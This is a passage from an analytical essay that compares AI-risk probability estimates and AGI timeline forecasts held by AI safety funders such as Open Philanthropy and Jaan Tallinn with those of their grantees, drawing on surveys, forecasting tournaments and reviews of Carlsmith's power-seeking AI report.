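Open Philanthropy's lowest judge, at 5%, gave odds about 14 times those of the median superforecaster. Some of that gap comes from differences between the questions. The judges were asked about any existential catastrophe from loss of control, and they assumed AGI by 2070. Suppose the superforecasters thought AGI by 2070 was only 50% likely and, like Greenblatt, expected a quarter of takeovers to end in extinction. Their 0.38% would then become about 3%, near the bottom of the range, and the AI specialists' 3% would become 24%, well inside it. Both assumptions are generous,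 and the superforecasters may not have accepted either. Still, the gap between the forecasters and the judges could be far smaller than it is in the raw numbers.

Schukraft notes that Open Philanthropy did not pay for the tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its first grants to FRI and the prize came afterwards. The grants database also lists a later $10,080,000 for FRI's general support. Publishing forecasts that challenged the funder's view of AI doesn't seem to have hurt FRI's funding.

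### The matched claims

The ten organisations below are not a random sample. Drawing them strictly from a grant database, as the procedure specifies, would give far more organisations like GovAI and far fewer like MIRI.

| Organisation | Funder, date and rough share of money | Public claim | Compared with the funder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Redwood Research | Coefficient, $36M in 2025, probably most | Shlegeris: 35% for AI takeover within ten years | Inside |
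| Epoch AI | Coefficient, about $48M since 2022, about 95% of itemised gifts | Neutral on AI progress | No figure |
| FAR.AI | Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and others, over $30M in 2025 | Nobody on the usual lists | No figure |
| GovAI | Open Philanthropy, $2.5M in 2024; Tallinn, $0.8M in 2025 | Nobody on the usual lists | No figure |
| METR | Audacious Project, about $17M in 2024; Tallinn, $0.5M in 2025, a small share | Barnes: a strong warning without a probability | No figure |
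| CAIS | Open Philanthropy, $11.1M in 2022–23, most; Tallinn, $0.3M in 2025 | Hendrycks: over 80% | Far above Open Philanthropy, just; near Tallinn |
| MIRI | Open Philanthropy, $14.8M up to 2021, almost half; Tallinn, $1.6M in 2025, mostly conditional | Yudkowsky: over 95% | Far above Open Philanthropy; far above Tallinn, just |
| FLI | Buterin, 2021, the largest donor by far | Tegmark: over 90% | Far above |
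| AI Futures Project | Tallinn, $2.0M in 2025 | Kokotajlo: 70–80%, for AI taking control | Inside |
| FRI | Open Philanthropy, $6.3M in 2022 and $10.1M later | Forecasters' medians of 0.38% and 3% | Not its own claim; the forecasters are below |

### How the rules change the result

If we count only organisations whose leader has given a number, and match each with its biggest known funder, past or present, the leaders of three out of five (CAIS, MIRI and FLI) give risk estimates far above their funder's. A critic of "doomers" would choose this way of counting.

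The mismatch is much smaller if we count only funders that made a grant in 2025 or 2026. CAIS's estimate becomes near its funders', because Tallinn has replaced Open Philanthropy. FLI is excluded because its money came mainly from its endowment. MIRI's estimate is still far above its funders', but only barely, so one organisation in four is far above. Including the five organisations without a figure of their own makes it one in nine, although five of the nine are then unknown.

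The comparison also depends on whose opinions count as the grantee's. If all staff count, METR's side includes Ajeya Cotra, whose "more likely than not" depends on several conditions, and Greenblatt, who is also on its staff page. Cotra is hard to place because her METR staff profile, *Ajeya Cotra*, shows that she was still working on Coefficient's AI strategy in 2025. Her 2022 statement belongs on the funder's side for grants made while she was at Coefficient, and on the grantee's side for METR now.

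Including staff can also reveal grantees whose risk estimates are lower than their funders'. The philosopher William MacAskill, who works at Forethought, puts the risk at 1–10%. SFF recommended $103,000 of Tallinn's money for Forethought in 2025, and even MacAskill's upper figure is far below Tallinn's 35%. Epoch's staff are split, so a range would summarize their views best. Anonymous surveys that record where people work capture such differences much better than a search for public remarks.

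The quieter grantees carry more weight when grantees are compared by funding instead of by number of organisations. Open Philanthropy and Coefficient have given about $26 million to MIRI and CAIS, with the last of those grants in 2023, while Redwood and Epoch have received about $100 million between them. Four grantees don't represent the whole portfolio, but this split is some evidence against the claim that the largest funder pays people to be far more alarmed than it is.

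The fairest rule is probably to compare each person's claim with the estimates of whoever was funding them when they made it, and to treat the views of organisations that have made no public claim as unknown instead of assuming that they agree. By that rule, Hendrycks's estimate was far above that of the funder that had supplied slightly more than half of his money, and Tegmark's was far above that of the donor behind much of his institute's endowment. The estimates of the other two leaders whose figures can be dated, Shlegeris and Kokotajlo, were within their funders' ranges.

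### Why public lists overstate the gap

The usual lists of p(doom) estimates include only people who have given a number, and most grantees haven't. SFF's 2025 table has 88 entries, and only a handful are for organisations with a founder, director or prominent researcher on the lists. Redwood, Epoch, METR, FAR.AI and GovAI have nobody on them. A reader who relies on these lists for grantees' estimates will find Yudkowsky, Tegmark, Hendrycks and Kokotajlo, all at 70% or more.

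The missing organisations could change the answer a lot. The five leaders with a figure in the table have a median of over 80%. If the heads of the other five organisations privately held 20%, the median of all ten would be about 28%, and if they held 60%, it would be 60%. Public statements don't show which is closer, and Barnes's warning is a good reason not to assume that leaders who haven't given a figure hold 20%.

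Alarming estimates also get more publicity. After Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly in September 2026, Axios described the odds in circulation as "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher". Kokotajlo's 70% became the title of a podcast episode, while his correction appeared only in the two-hour recording. If he had said 15%, the title would probably have been about something else.

The p(doom) lists also miss much of the alarm among funders. They include Buterin at 12%, but they don't identify Zvi Mowshowitz, at 70%, as someone who helped decide where Tallinn's money went in 2024 and 2025. Mowshowitz is also a donor, and MIRI's contributors page lists $25,010 from him. The same page lists $72,684 from Shlegeris, who runs one of Coefficient's largest grantees. Sorting the names on a p(doom) list into funders and grantees by their best-known job puts some of the most worried funders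 in the wrong group or in neither.

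## Comparing funders and grantees who answered the same question

A questionnaire sent to a funder's staff and its grantees at the same time avoids most of the problems with public remarks. Everyone answers about the same event, and people who would not state a p(doom) publicly can give one anonymously.

Several surveys have asked people who work on AI risk for their estimates, but apparently only one has published individual answers along with respondents' workplaces. Rob Bensinger ran that survey in May 2021, while he worked at MIRI. The four Open Philanthropy answers that came up in the argument over Nick Beckstead's 15% came from it.

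### The 2021 survey

Bensinger asked two questions about how likely it is that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been. One asked about this happening because humanity doesn't do enough technical AI safety research, and the other about it happening because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. Neither question had a deadline or assumed that AGI would arrive.

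For the first question, respondents were to compare our future with that of a similar world that made a huge research effort, such as ten thousand top researchers working together for 200 years before AGI. Someone who expects companies to ignore good safety research should therefore give a lower answer to the first question than to the second. The second question is closer to what most people mean by losing control of AI, so it is the better one for comparing funders with grantees.

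The funder's staff and the grantees read the same wording, though the word "drastically" was open to interpretation. Bensinger said afterwards that he would count losing 10% of the future's value as an existential catastrophe, while others in the discussion took the term to mean losing most of it.

Bensinger sent the survey directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts shared it with people at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research institute that closed in 2024. Of roughly 117 people who received it, 44 replied (38%). Bensinger published their answers in a spreadsheet, without names and in random order. Respondents could choose to name their workplace, and 27 did.

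MIRI and FHI were both Open Philanthropy grantees at the time. MIRI (2020) expected the funder to cover roughly 60% of its 2020 and 2021 budgets. About a fifth of the new two-year grant came from Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur working with Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* records awards of up to £13.4 million over three years from July 2018. Beckstead was the grant investigator. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* also lists $3.1 million for the institute's research scholars in 2021.

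These are the results by workplace, calculated from the spreadsheet:

| Workplace | People | Second question: range | Median | Mean | First question: range | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 6–50% | 43% | 35% | 5–25% | 18% | 16% |
| FHI | 10 | 10–56% | 15% | 27% | 8–50% | 10% | 19% |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 15% and 63% | 39% | 39% | 10% and 68% | 39% | 39% |
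| MIRI | 5 | 66–98% | 70% | 80% | 26–98% | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 2–30% | 26% | 21% | 2–25% | 13% | 13% |
| Not given | 17 | 3–95% | 35% | 45% | 3–92% | 20% | 33% |

One of the 17 people without a workplace answered with wide ranges, so the calculations exclude that person. Across everyone else, the median was 20% on the first question and 30% on the second. The two people from Berkeley disagree too much for their answers to support any conclusion about CHAI.

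### MIRI and the funder

On the second question, all five people from MIRI gave higher answers than all four from Open Philanthropy. If views did not differ between the two workplaces, any four of the nine people would be equally likely to give the four lowest answers. There are 126 possible groups of four, so the chance that the lowest four would all be from Open Philanthropy is one in 126. The chance is one in 63 if we also count the reverse result, with everyone from MIRI below everyone from Open Philanthropy. One commenter had predicted beforehand that MIRI's estimates would be much higher than everyone else's, so nobody found this pattern by searching the data.

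The ranking doesn't measure the size of the gap. Open Philanthropy's highest answer was 50%, so under the rule used for public claims, an estimate counts as far above the funder's only if it reaches 80%. Two of the five MIRI answers, 96% and 98%, reach it. The other three, 66%, 70% and 70%, have odds about twice those given by the two most worried people at Open Philanthropy. Taking Eliezer Yudkowsky's "over 95%" as MIRI's view would overstate how far most of these five were from their funder.

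The funder's answers are also less firm than they look in the table. One of the two people at 50% wrote that they hadn't thought much about the probabilities. The other included futures in which AI shapes muddled human preferences into something arbitrary, and doubted that this was quite what Bensinger meant. The person at 35% had not worked on AI for about four years. Only the person at 6% left no comment. If both people at 50% had read the question more narrowly and answered, say, 30%, the funder's highest answer would have been 35%, and four of the five MIRI answers would have been far above it.

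On the first question, every MIRI answer was also higher than every Open Philanthropy answer, but only narrowly, since MIRI's lowest was 26% and Open Philanthropy's highest was 25%. The same nine people answered both questions, so this is not an independent test. The gap is larger, though, because three of the five MIRI answers (80%, 96% and 98%) are far above 25%.

All four Open Philanthropy staff gave a lower answer to the first question than to the second, two of them by at least 30 points. They seem to have thought that much of the danger would remain even after an enormous research effort. One explained that work on deployment seemed very important and didn't count as technical research. At MIRI, two people gave a higher answer to the first question and three gave a lower one.

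### The Future of Humanity Institute and the funder

FHI's answers are not clearly higher or lower than the funder's. If we pair each of the ten people at FHI with each of the four at Open Philanthropy, the FHI answer to the first question is higher in 17 pairs, lower in 21 and equal in 2. On the second question it is higher in 16, lower in 20 and equal in 4.

This is weak evidence that they agreed, because few people answered and their answers varied widely. FHI's mean on the second question is about 8 points below the funder's, but a standard 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 39 points below to 22 points above, so a large real difference in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

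Beckstead is perhaps a better comparison for FHI than the four anonymous staff, because he investigated its main grant. Six of the ten people at FHI gave estimates between 10% and 15%, and he published an estimate of 15% the following year. The match may be partly coincidence, because he assumed AGI by 2070 and they didn't. The other four people at FHI gave estimates of 40% to 56%, which the median of 15% doesn't show.

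The 15 grantees from FHI and MIRI should not be treated as one group, because answers to the second question differed greatly between the two institutes. Their combined mean is 45%, 10 percentage points above Open Philanthropy's, but that figure depends mostly on how many people from each institute happened to reply.

### Missing workplaces and missing people

Nobody who named a workplace other than MIRI gave more than 63% on the second question. Five of the 16 usable answers without a workplace were 70% or higher. Some of these high answers may have come from MIRI, since Bensinger had invited 17 people there and only five said they worked there. Others may have come from pessimists elsewhere who preferred not to be linked to their employer.

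The result for MIRI depends on where these five people worked. If even one of them worked at Open Philanthropy, MIRI's answers would no longer all be higher than the funder's. If all five worked at MIRI and the others who left their affiliation blank worked at neither organisation, all ten MIRI answers would be higher than all four from Open Philanthropy, which would happen by chance in one of 1,001 orderings.

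Nobody knows what the 73 or so people who didn't reply would have said. Bensinger suggested that some respondents may have given higher answers because they knew he considered the risk high, or because he worked at MIRI. He also checked whether MIRI staff were more likely to reply. They made up about 15% of the people invited and 19% of the respondents who named their workplace, a small difference.

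In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would give a probability above 10% to a claim much like the one in his first question. Only 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) did, which is some evidence that the responses were not strongly biased towards people who agreed with him.

### People who estimated the same six premises

Open Philanthropy also asked outsiders to review Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and give their own probabilities for its six premises. It published twelve of the reviews between 2021 and 2023. They are a rare case in which people connected with grantees worked step by step through the same argument as a funder's researcher.

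| Reviewer | The AI is feasible by 2070 | Safe versions are much harder to build | Humanity loses power for good | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nate Soares, MIRI | 85% | 95% | Not given separately | Over 77% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, later of the AI Futures Project | 77% | 75% | 95% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland, later a co-author of *AI 2027* | 65% | 75% | 80% | 30% |
| Joe Carlsmith's original figures | 65% | 40% | 40% | 5% |
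| Leopold Aschenbrenner, who joined the Future Fund in 2022 | 25% | 40% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel, who has directed GovAI for several years | 30% | 15% | 30% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad, philosopher | 75% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |

Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, except Soares's 95% in the second column, which is conditional only on the AI being feasible. The table leaves out the premises about incentives, damage above $1 trillion, and whether the outcome counts as an existential catastrophe.

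The twelve overall estimates run from 0.00002% to over 77%, with a median of about 3%, slightly below Carlsmith's original 5%. Open Philanthropy picked the reviewers and presumably wanted a mixture of opinions, so the median doesn't represent any larger group. The table is more useful for showing where people disagreed. Garfinkel and Kokotajlo gave 30% and 77% that the technology would be feasible in time, and 15% and 75% that it would be hard to make safe. The second gap is much larger in odds.

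Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 44%, but he gave an overall estimate of 65%. In his review he raised the same worry as Yudkowsky about multiplying many stages. His estimate was already that high several years before Jaan Tallinn's 2025 grant to his project, and it has risen only slightly since.

Garfinkel's 0.4% fills a gap in the matched claims, which had no figure for GovAI. The odds are about 13 times lower than those of Carlsmith's original estimate, but Garfinkel's figure is old and covers only one route to catastrophe, and he may well have changed his mind.

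Open Philanthropy also paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to have 21 superforecasters review the report. Working individually in September 2022, they gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the six-premise catastrophe. They then worked as a team, and the median was 1% after a final update in May 2023, by which time more superforecasters had joined.

Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters almost the same question about risk as Open Philanthropy's essay contest that spring, except that the catastrophe had to occur by 2200. Their final median was 6%, just inside the contest judges' range of 5% to 50%. Some of the large gap between superforecasters and Open Philanthropy's staff in other comparisons therefore came from differences in the questions they were asked.

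### Why another survey gave a much lower median

In August 2020, nine months before Bensinger's survey, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* to a similar group of 135 people, and 75 of them replied. They worked on AI safety or governance, either independently or at a dozen organisations including Open Philanthropy, MIRI, FHI and CHAI. The mean probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 23% and the median was 10%, compared with 40% and 30% on Bensinger's second question.

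The lower result is surprising because their question also included deliberate misuse and wars made worse by AI, whereas Bensinger's second question was only about AI that doesn't do what its deployers intended. The median respondent put only half of the probability on scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control.

One of the people who ran the earlier survey suggested that MIRI was part of the explanation. Only one of the 43 respondents who named a workplace in that survey worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's. But removing those five from Bensinger's data lowers the mean from 40% to 35% and leaves the median at 30%. Even if we also drop everyone who didn't name a workplace, in case some of them worked at MIRI, the median is still 26%.

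Bensinger pointed to the answer format instead. He had asked for a probability, while the earlier survey offered a list of options, 14 of them below 10% and only two above 90%. This may have made low answers look more normal. The earlier survey was also longer and aimed at people who had taken time to form their own views, so different people may have replied. It's hard to say how much each difference contributed.

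The two surveys' medians, 10% and 30%, differ by an odds ratio of 3.9, just under the threshold for a meaningful gap between a grantee and a funder. The surveys covered overlapping groups less than a year apart, and the difference may have arisen without anyone changing their mind. It would be a mistake to compare a grantee's answer in one survey with a funder's answer in the other.

The earlier survey asked respondents where they worked, so its raw data might allow a second comparison of funders and grantees. The published results are a shortened version, with the rest offered on request. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports two more medians from the survey, about 5% for a catastrophe within 50 years and about 25% if nobody makes a directed effort to prevent one. The 25% figure is the closest the field as a whole has come to answering the hypothetical behind Tallinn's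 "80% doomed or something", although he imagined only himself giving up.

### The worried group that the funder's staff recommended

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an experiment that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023, funded by Open Philanthropy. It brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. To recruit the concerned group, the organisers started with recommendations from Open Philanthropy staff, then searched more widely for safety researchers and generalist researchers, for example at Epoch AI.

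For eight weeks the two groups read background material, argued on a forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view. The results for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 were:

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at end | Range at end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4–55% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001–2% |

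The concerned group's final estimates covered nearly the same range as those of the judges of Open Philanthropy's essay contest, who answered at around the same time. The similarity probably reflects whom the funder's staff regarded as good spokespeople more than the views of grantees in general. The sceptics' preparatory reading included a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, so they were partly arguing against the funder's own case.

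The definition was also much narrower than the contest's. A catastrophe had to involve extinction, or a collapse that left fewer than a million people alive or reduced the world economy to under $1 trillion a year for a million years. A permanent AI takeover that left billions of people alive and the economy running wouldn't count. One concerned participant lowered their estimate because they had moved some probability to takeovers of that kind. The group's estimates for losing control of AI would therefore have been higher than 20%.

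Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, and none raised them. Three of the six cited how policymakers and the public responded to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, rather than the sceptics' arguments. So the narrower gap isn't good evidence that talking to people outside the field lowers a grantee's estimate.

The choice of event and deadline affected the size of the disagreement more than the discussion did. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and very low human well-being. The median was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics, an odds ratio of 1.6. For catastrophe by 2100, the odds ratio between the final medians was about 200.

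### The 2026 summit survey

The most recent estimates from people who run AI safety organisations come from the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only event that the Centre for Effective Altruism held in 2026. In February the organisers asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The published results cover the 59 people who agreed to share their answers.

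The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. About three-quarters of the attendees therefore fall within the contest judges' 2023 range. All the best-known grantees on the public p(doom) lists give 70% or more, but only nine attendees did, so at most nine could count as far above the judges.

The question wasn't limited to AI, though, and at least one respondent attributed most of their probability to the effects of technology in general, such as nuclear war. Attendees also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One put extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't call a future disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. So an attendee who answered 25% could be more or less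 worried about AI than a judge who answered 15%.

Commenters also criticised the invitations. One said the organisers had selected heavily for people with the outlook common in effective altruism and at two shared offices, one in Berkeley and one in Oxford, and guessed that this group does about 30% of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another listed five groups outside it, including those around MIRI, PauseAI and academic machine learning. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

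One of the organisers accepted that an event about existential risk selects for people with that outlook, but said that attendees held a wide range of opinions and that many had thought about the questions long before the event. The direction of any bias is unclear, because more people from MIRI's and PauseAI's circles would probably have raised the median and more academics would probably have lowered it.

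Funders and grantees were presumably both at the summit, but the organisers published no breakdown by employer. The published figures could be the same even if every funder had said 15% and every grantee 30%. The organisers also gave no breakdown for the survey's median AGI date of 2033.

### Newer surveys

Later surveys have the same gap. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the answers that AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public gave between 19 May and 10 June 2026, but the published results don't separate experts who receive AI safety grants from those who don't. The experts' median probability of AI killing more than 10% of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 was 10% if AI progress is rapid up to 2030, and 2% if it is slow.

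Another survey, which the group AI Digest ran around the end of 2024, included at least one senior person from a funder. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that 421 people took part, mostly recruited through social media and a newsletter. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, ranked third for the accuracy of her forecasts about AI progress. The published results include neither her risk estimate, if she gave one, nor any comparison of her colleagues with their grantees.

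The 2021 answers from Open Philanthropy and FHI each have a standard deviation of about 20 points. With that much spread, a new survey comparing funders with grantees would need roughly 60 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 10 points, or about 16 in each group for a difference of 20. Few funders are likely to have 60 staff who work on AI. The summit's organisers could start more easily by publishing separate medians for the grantmakers and grantees who have already answered, provided each group is large enough to keep individuals anonymous.

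## Comparing forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive

A grantee and a funder who expect AGI in the same year can still give very different estimates of the risk of disaster, so timelines need their own comparison. The 2026 summit survey asked 59 people for both a date and a risk estimate, and those with later dates tended to give slightly lower risks. The correlation was −0.25, which means that dates account for roughly 6% of the variation in the risk estimates (0.25 squared).

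Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are also easier to check than risk estimates, because milestones such as revenue and test scores give partial evidence years before the predicted date.

### What has to arrive

| Milestone | Who forecast it | Definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformative AI | Karnofsky in 2016, Cotra in 2020 and 2022 | AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did |
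| AGI | Future Fund, 2022 | For any job a person can do, a program that does it for $25 an hour or less, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly |
| AGI | Contest judges, 2023 | AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less |
| AGI | Summit attendees, 2026 | AI that could do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone uses it that way |
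| Automated Coder | AI Futures Project | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI Futures Project | An AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Cotra in 2026, AI Futures Project | AI that beats the best human experts at virtually everything |

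A forecaster can expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and AGI, as the summit defined it, in 2033 without contradiction. The first milestone concerns one kind of work at one company, while the second includes physical jobs such as building houses and cutting hair. Several summit respondents said that physical jobs pushed their dates back, and one would have given a date one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer work.

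Timelines can also depend on assumptions that are easy to miss. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. Cotra's 2020 forecast did not try to model outside events that might halt AI research, as a commenter on her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) pointed out. He wrote that if regulation delayed AI by 20 years, all such forecasts would look bad in hindsight.

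### The funders' dates

In a 2016 post, Holden Karnofsky argued that the chance of transformative AI by 2036 was more than 10%, and Open Philanthropy lists the post among the reasons it began funding work on AI risk. His figure is a minimum, like Carlsmith's revised estimate of "over 10%".

Ajeya Cotra's *biological anchors* report of 2020 gave a full set of dates. She worked them out in roughly four steps:

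1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so she used several comparisons with biology. Some started from the computing power of a human brain. The most extreme counted all the computation in animal brains over evolutionary history, about 10^45 operations. (Training GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10^23.) She then took a weighted average.
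2. Estimate how quickly better algorithms would reduce that requirement.
3. Estimate how quickly computing would get cheaper, and how much companies would be willing to spend on one training run.
4. Find the year in which somebody could afford the run.

Cotra forecast the date when a transformative model would become affordable and used it as a stand-in for the date when transformative AI arrives. She said in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) that the real date could be sooner or later. The model she had in mind didn't need to be "full blown AGI".

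Ajeya Cotra's report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's summary. In 2022 she moved her personal median from about 2050 to about 2040, with 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. In 2023 her colleague Tom Davidson extended the model to include AI speeding up AI research, which moved its median from 2053 to 2043.

Nick Beckstead's forecast for the Future Fund put AGI much later than Cotra's revised forecast did. In autumn 2022 Beckstead gave AGI a 20% chance by 2043 and 60% by 2100. He said he had blended several intuitive models, and that his distribution put about twice as much probability on the early years as on the end of the century. Linear interpolation between Cotra's 2022 figures for 2040 and 2050 gives about 53% by 2043. Her odds for that year are therefore about 4.5 times his, although her milestone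 may be a little easier to reach.

Open Philanthropy told entrants to its 2023 essay contest that the judges' estimates on the same question ranged from about 10% to about 45%. Beckstead had offered $500,000 for moving his own estimate to either of those figures. The odds at the top of the judges' range are about 7 times those at the bottom, compared with 19 times for their estimates of risk, so they disagreed less about timing than about risk. Even the highest timing estimate was below the 53% implied by Cotra's figures.

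The funder's published dates may also have been later than some private ones. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post about Open Philanthropy recalls a private talk in 2018, hosted by about two people who worked closely with the organisation on AI. The hosts wanted to take early dates seriously but insisted on confidentiality because they feared others would conclude that AI was important to get into and miss the risk. This is one person's memory of an event that he couldn't describe in detail.

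Open Philanthropy's list of staff writings includes no timeline forecasts from after 2023, and it is hard to find a predicted date from anyone who now recommends AI grants at Coefficient Giving. Alexander Berger has conceded that people with short timelines were more accurate than he was, but he didn't give a year for his current view.

Cotra has been much more explicit, though she was moving to METR at around the same time. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave these chances for the end of 2026:

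- 10% for near-full automation of AI research, meaning that the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed
- 5% for top-expert-dominating AI
- 0.5% for an unrecoverable loss of control over some population of AI systems

Other forecasters told her that the 10% seemed a bit high. A few weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she decided that it was about right after all. She thought full automation of AI research was much more likely in the next three to five years than in 2026, but she no longer saw any solid trend that ruled out 2026.

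### The grantees' dates

The right funder to compare with Epoch AI is Coefficient, and for the AI Futures Project it is Jaan Tallinn. For MIRI, it was Open Philanthropy until about 2021 and is now Tallinn.

**MIRI.** The best comparison dates from autumn 2022, during the argument over Beckstead's figures. Rob Bensinger wrote that Cotra's median for AGI was 18 years away (2040) and that the last person he had asked at MIRI said 14 (2036). He considered the two camps "super close" on timelines and expected a much larger gap between people who work on AI risk and people who work on animal welfare. The MIRI figure came from one person, and Bensinger noted that plenty of individuals fell outside 2036–2040. The two groups were further apart on risk. In Bensinger's 2021 survey, every MIRI answer was above every answer from Open Philanthropy. Eliezer Yudkowsky has given few dates, though he once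 offered the economist Bryan Caplan 50-50 odds on 2030, not entirely seriously.

Matthew Barnett, who worked at Epoch AI for several years, built a model that gave a median of 2037 for transformative AI, close to Cotra's 2040. He described it in *Updating my AI timelines*, written soon after ChatGPT came out, but didn't have much confidence in it.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, depicts AI going from fully automating coding to superintelligence within 2027. That date was closer to the authors' single most likely year than to their median, though many readers took it for the median. The most likely year can come long before the median when a forecaster also allows for very late dates. In January 2026, the project's Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 10%-to-90% range for superintelligence of 2027 to 2195.

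His co-author Eli Lifland had a median of 2031 for AGI or top-expert-dominating AI when *AI 2027*, the field's most famous short-timeline scenario, came out. Lifland's median moved to 2033 that July, after the team corrected its model and saw evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down, and to 2035 by November. In early 2026 his median was therefore later than that of the typical summit attendee, who answered 2033 in February. The summit's definition included physical work, so the difference would be slightly larger if both forecasts used the same definition.

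In April 2026, the project's forecasts moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The forecasts barely changed in August, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, started using coding speed-ups and company revenue as evidence. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog noticed that Kokotajlo's probability of top-expert-dominating AI by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25% to 23%.

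In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues brought their forecasts forward sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%, and all of them expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The main cause of the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. The team calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of this happening by November 2026.

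The team checked the new date in several ways. Simple extrapolations put the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate had a median of February 2027.

Tallinn mostly defers to *AI 2027*, so there is little on the funder's side to compare these dates with. The grantees expect advanced AI much sooner than the 2023 judges did. No judge gave AGI by 2043 more than a 45% chance, and these grantees think something similar is about as likely by the end of 2027. But the judges answered more than three years earlier, and almost everyone has changed their forecast since. The latest median in the summit survey was 2045, so by February 2026 nearly every attendee thought AGI by 2043 was more likely than not.

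### Whose dates held up better?

Cotra's 2020 median now looks too late, because effective compute has grown faster than she expected. Effective compute is the amount of computation in a training run multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the forecasts of Cotra and Davidson with data from Epoch. They had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Growth of 12 orders of magnitude, roughly the increase needed in Cotra's model, takes about 22 years at the forecast rate and 12 at the actual rate.

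The funder's forecast, by Cotra, was close on spending and the price of computing but far too low on algorithmic progress, which it put at about 30% a year. Epoch, a grantee, measured about 200%. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. She assumed it would halve only about every two and a half years, because she thought narrow benchmarks would overstate progress towards transformative AI. She wrote at the time that she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model. By 2022, a commenter on her update had heard from Jaime Sevilla, who runs Epoch, that efficiency was doubling every year. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, it forecast AGI in 2030.

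Some people think a bad parameter only partly explains the forecast's error. A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had more or less fixed the answer in advance, and that with the right figure for algorithmic progress, other figures would have shifted to keep the date reasonable-sounding. This is hard to test, but the model was certainly flexible. A commenter who appears to be Kokotajlo recalls replacing each parameter in Cotra's spreadsheet with his own estimate and getting about 2030. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that estimating the compute AGI needs is the hard part, that Cotra got it seriously wrong, and that Kokotajlo's main improvement was to replace the anchors with his own estimates. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective judges the anchors less harshly, because dropping all but the most plausible one hardly changes the result.

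Yudkowsky was right that 2052 was too late. He had expected that either deep learning would pay off sooner or researchers would find something better first, and deep learning did pay off sooner. But he published very few dates, so there isn't much to score.

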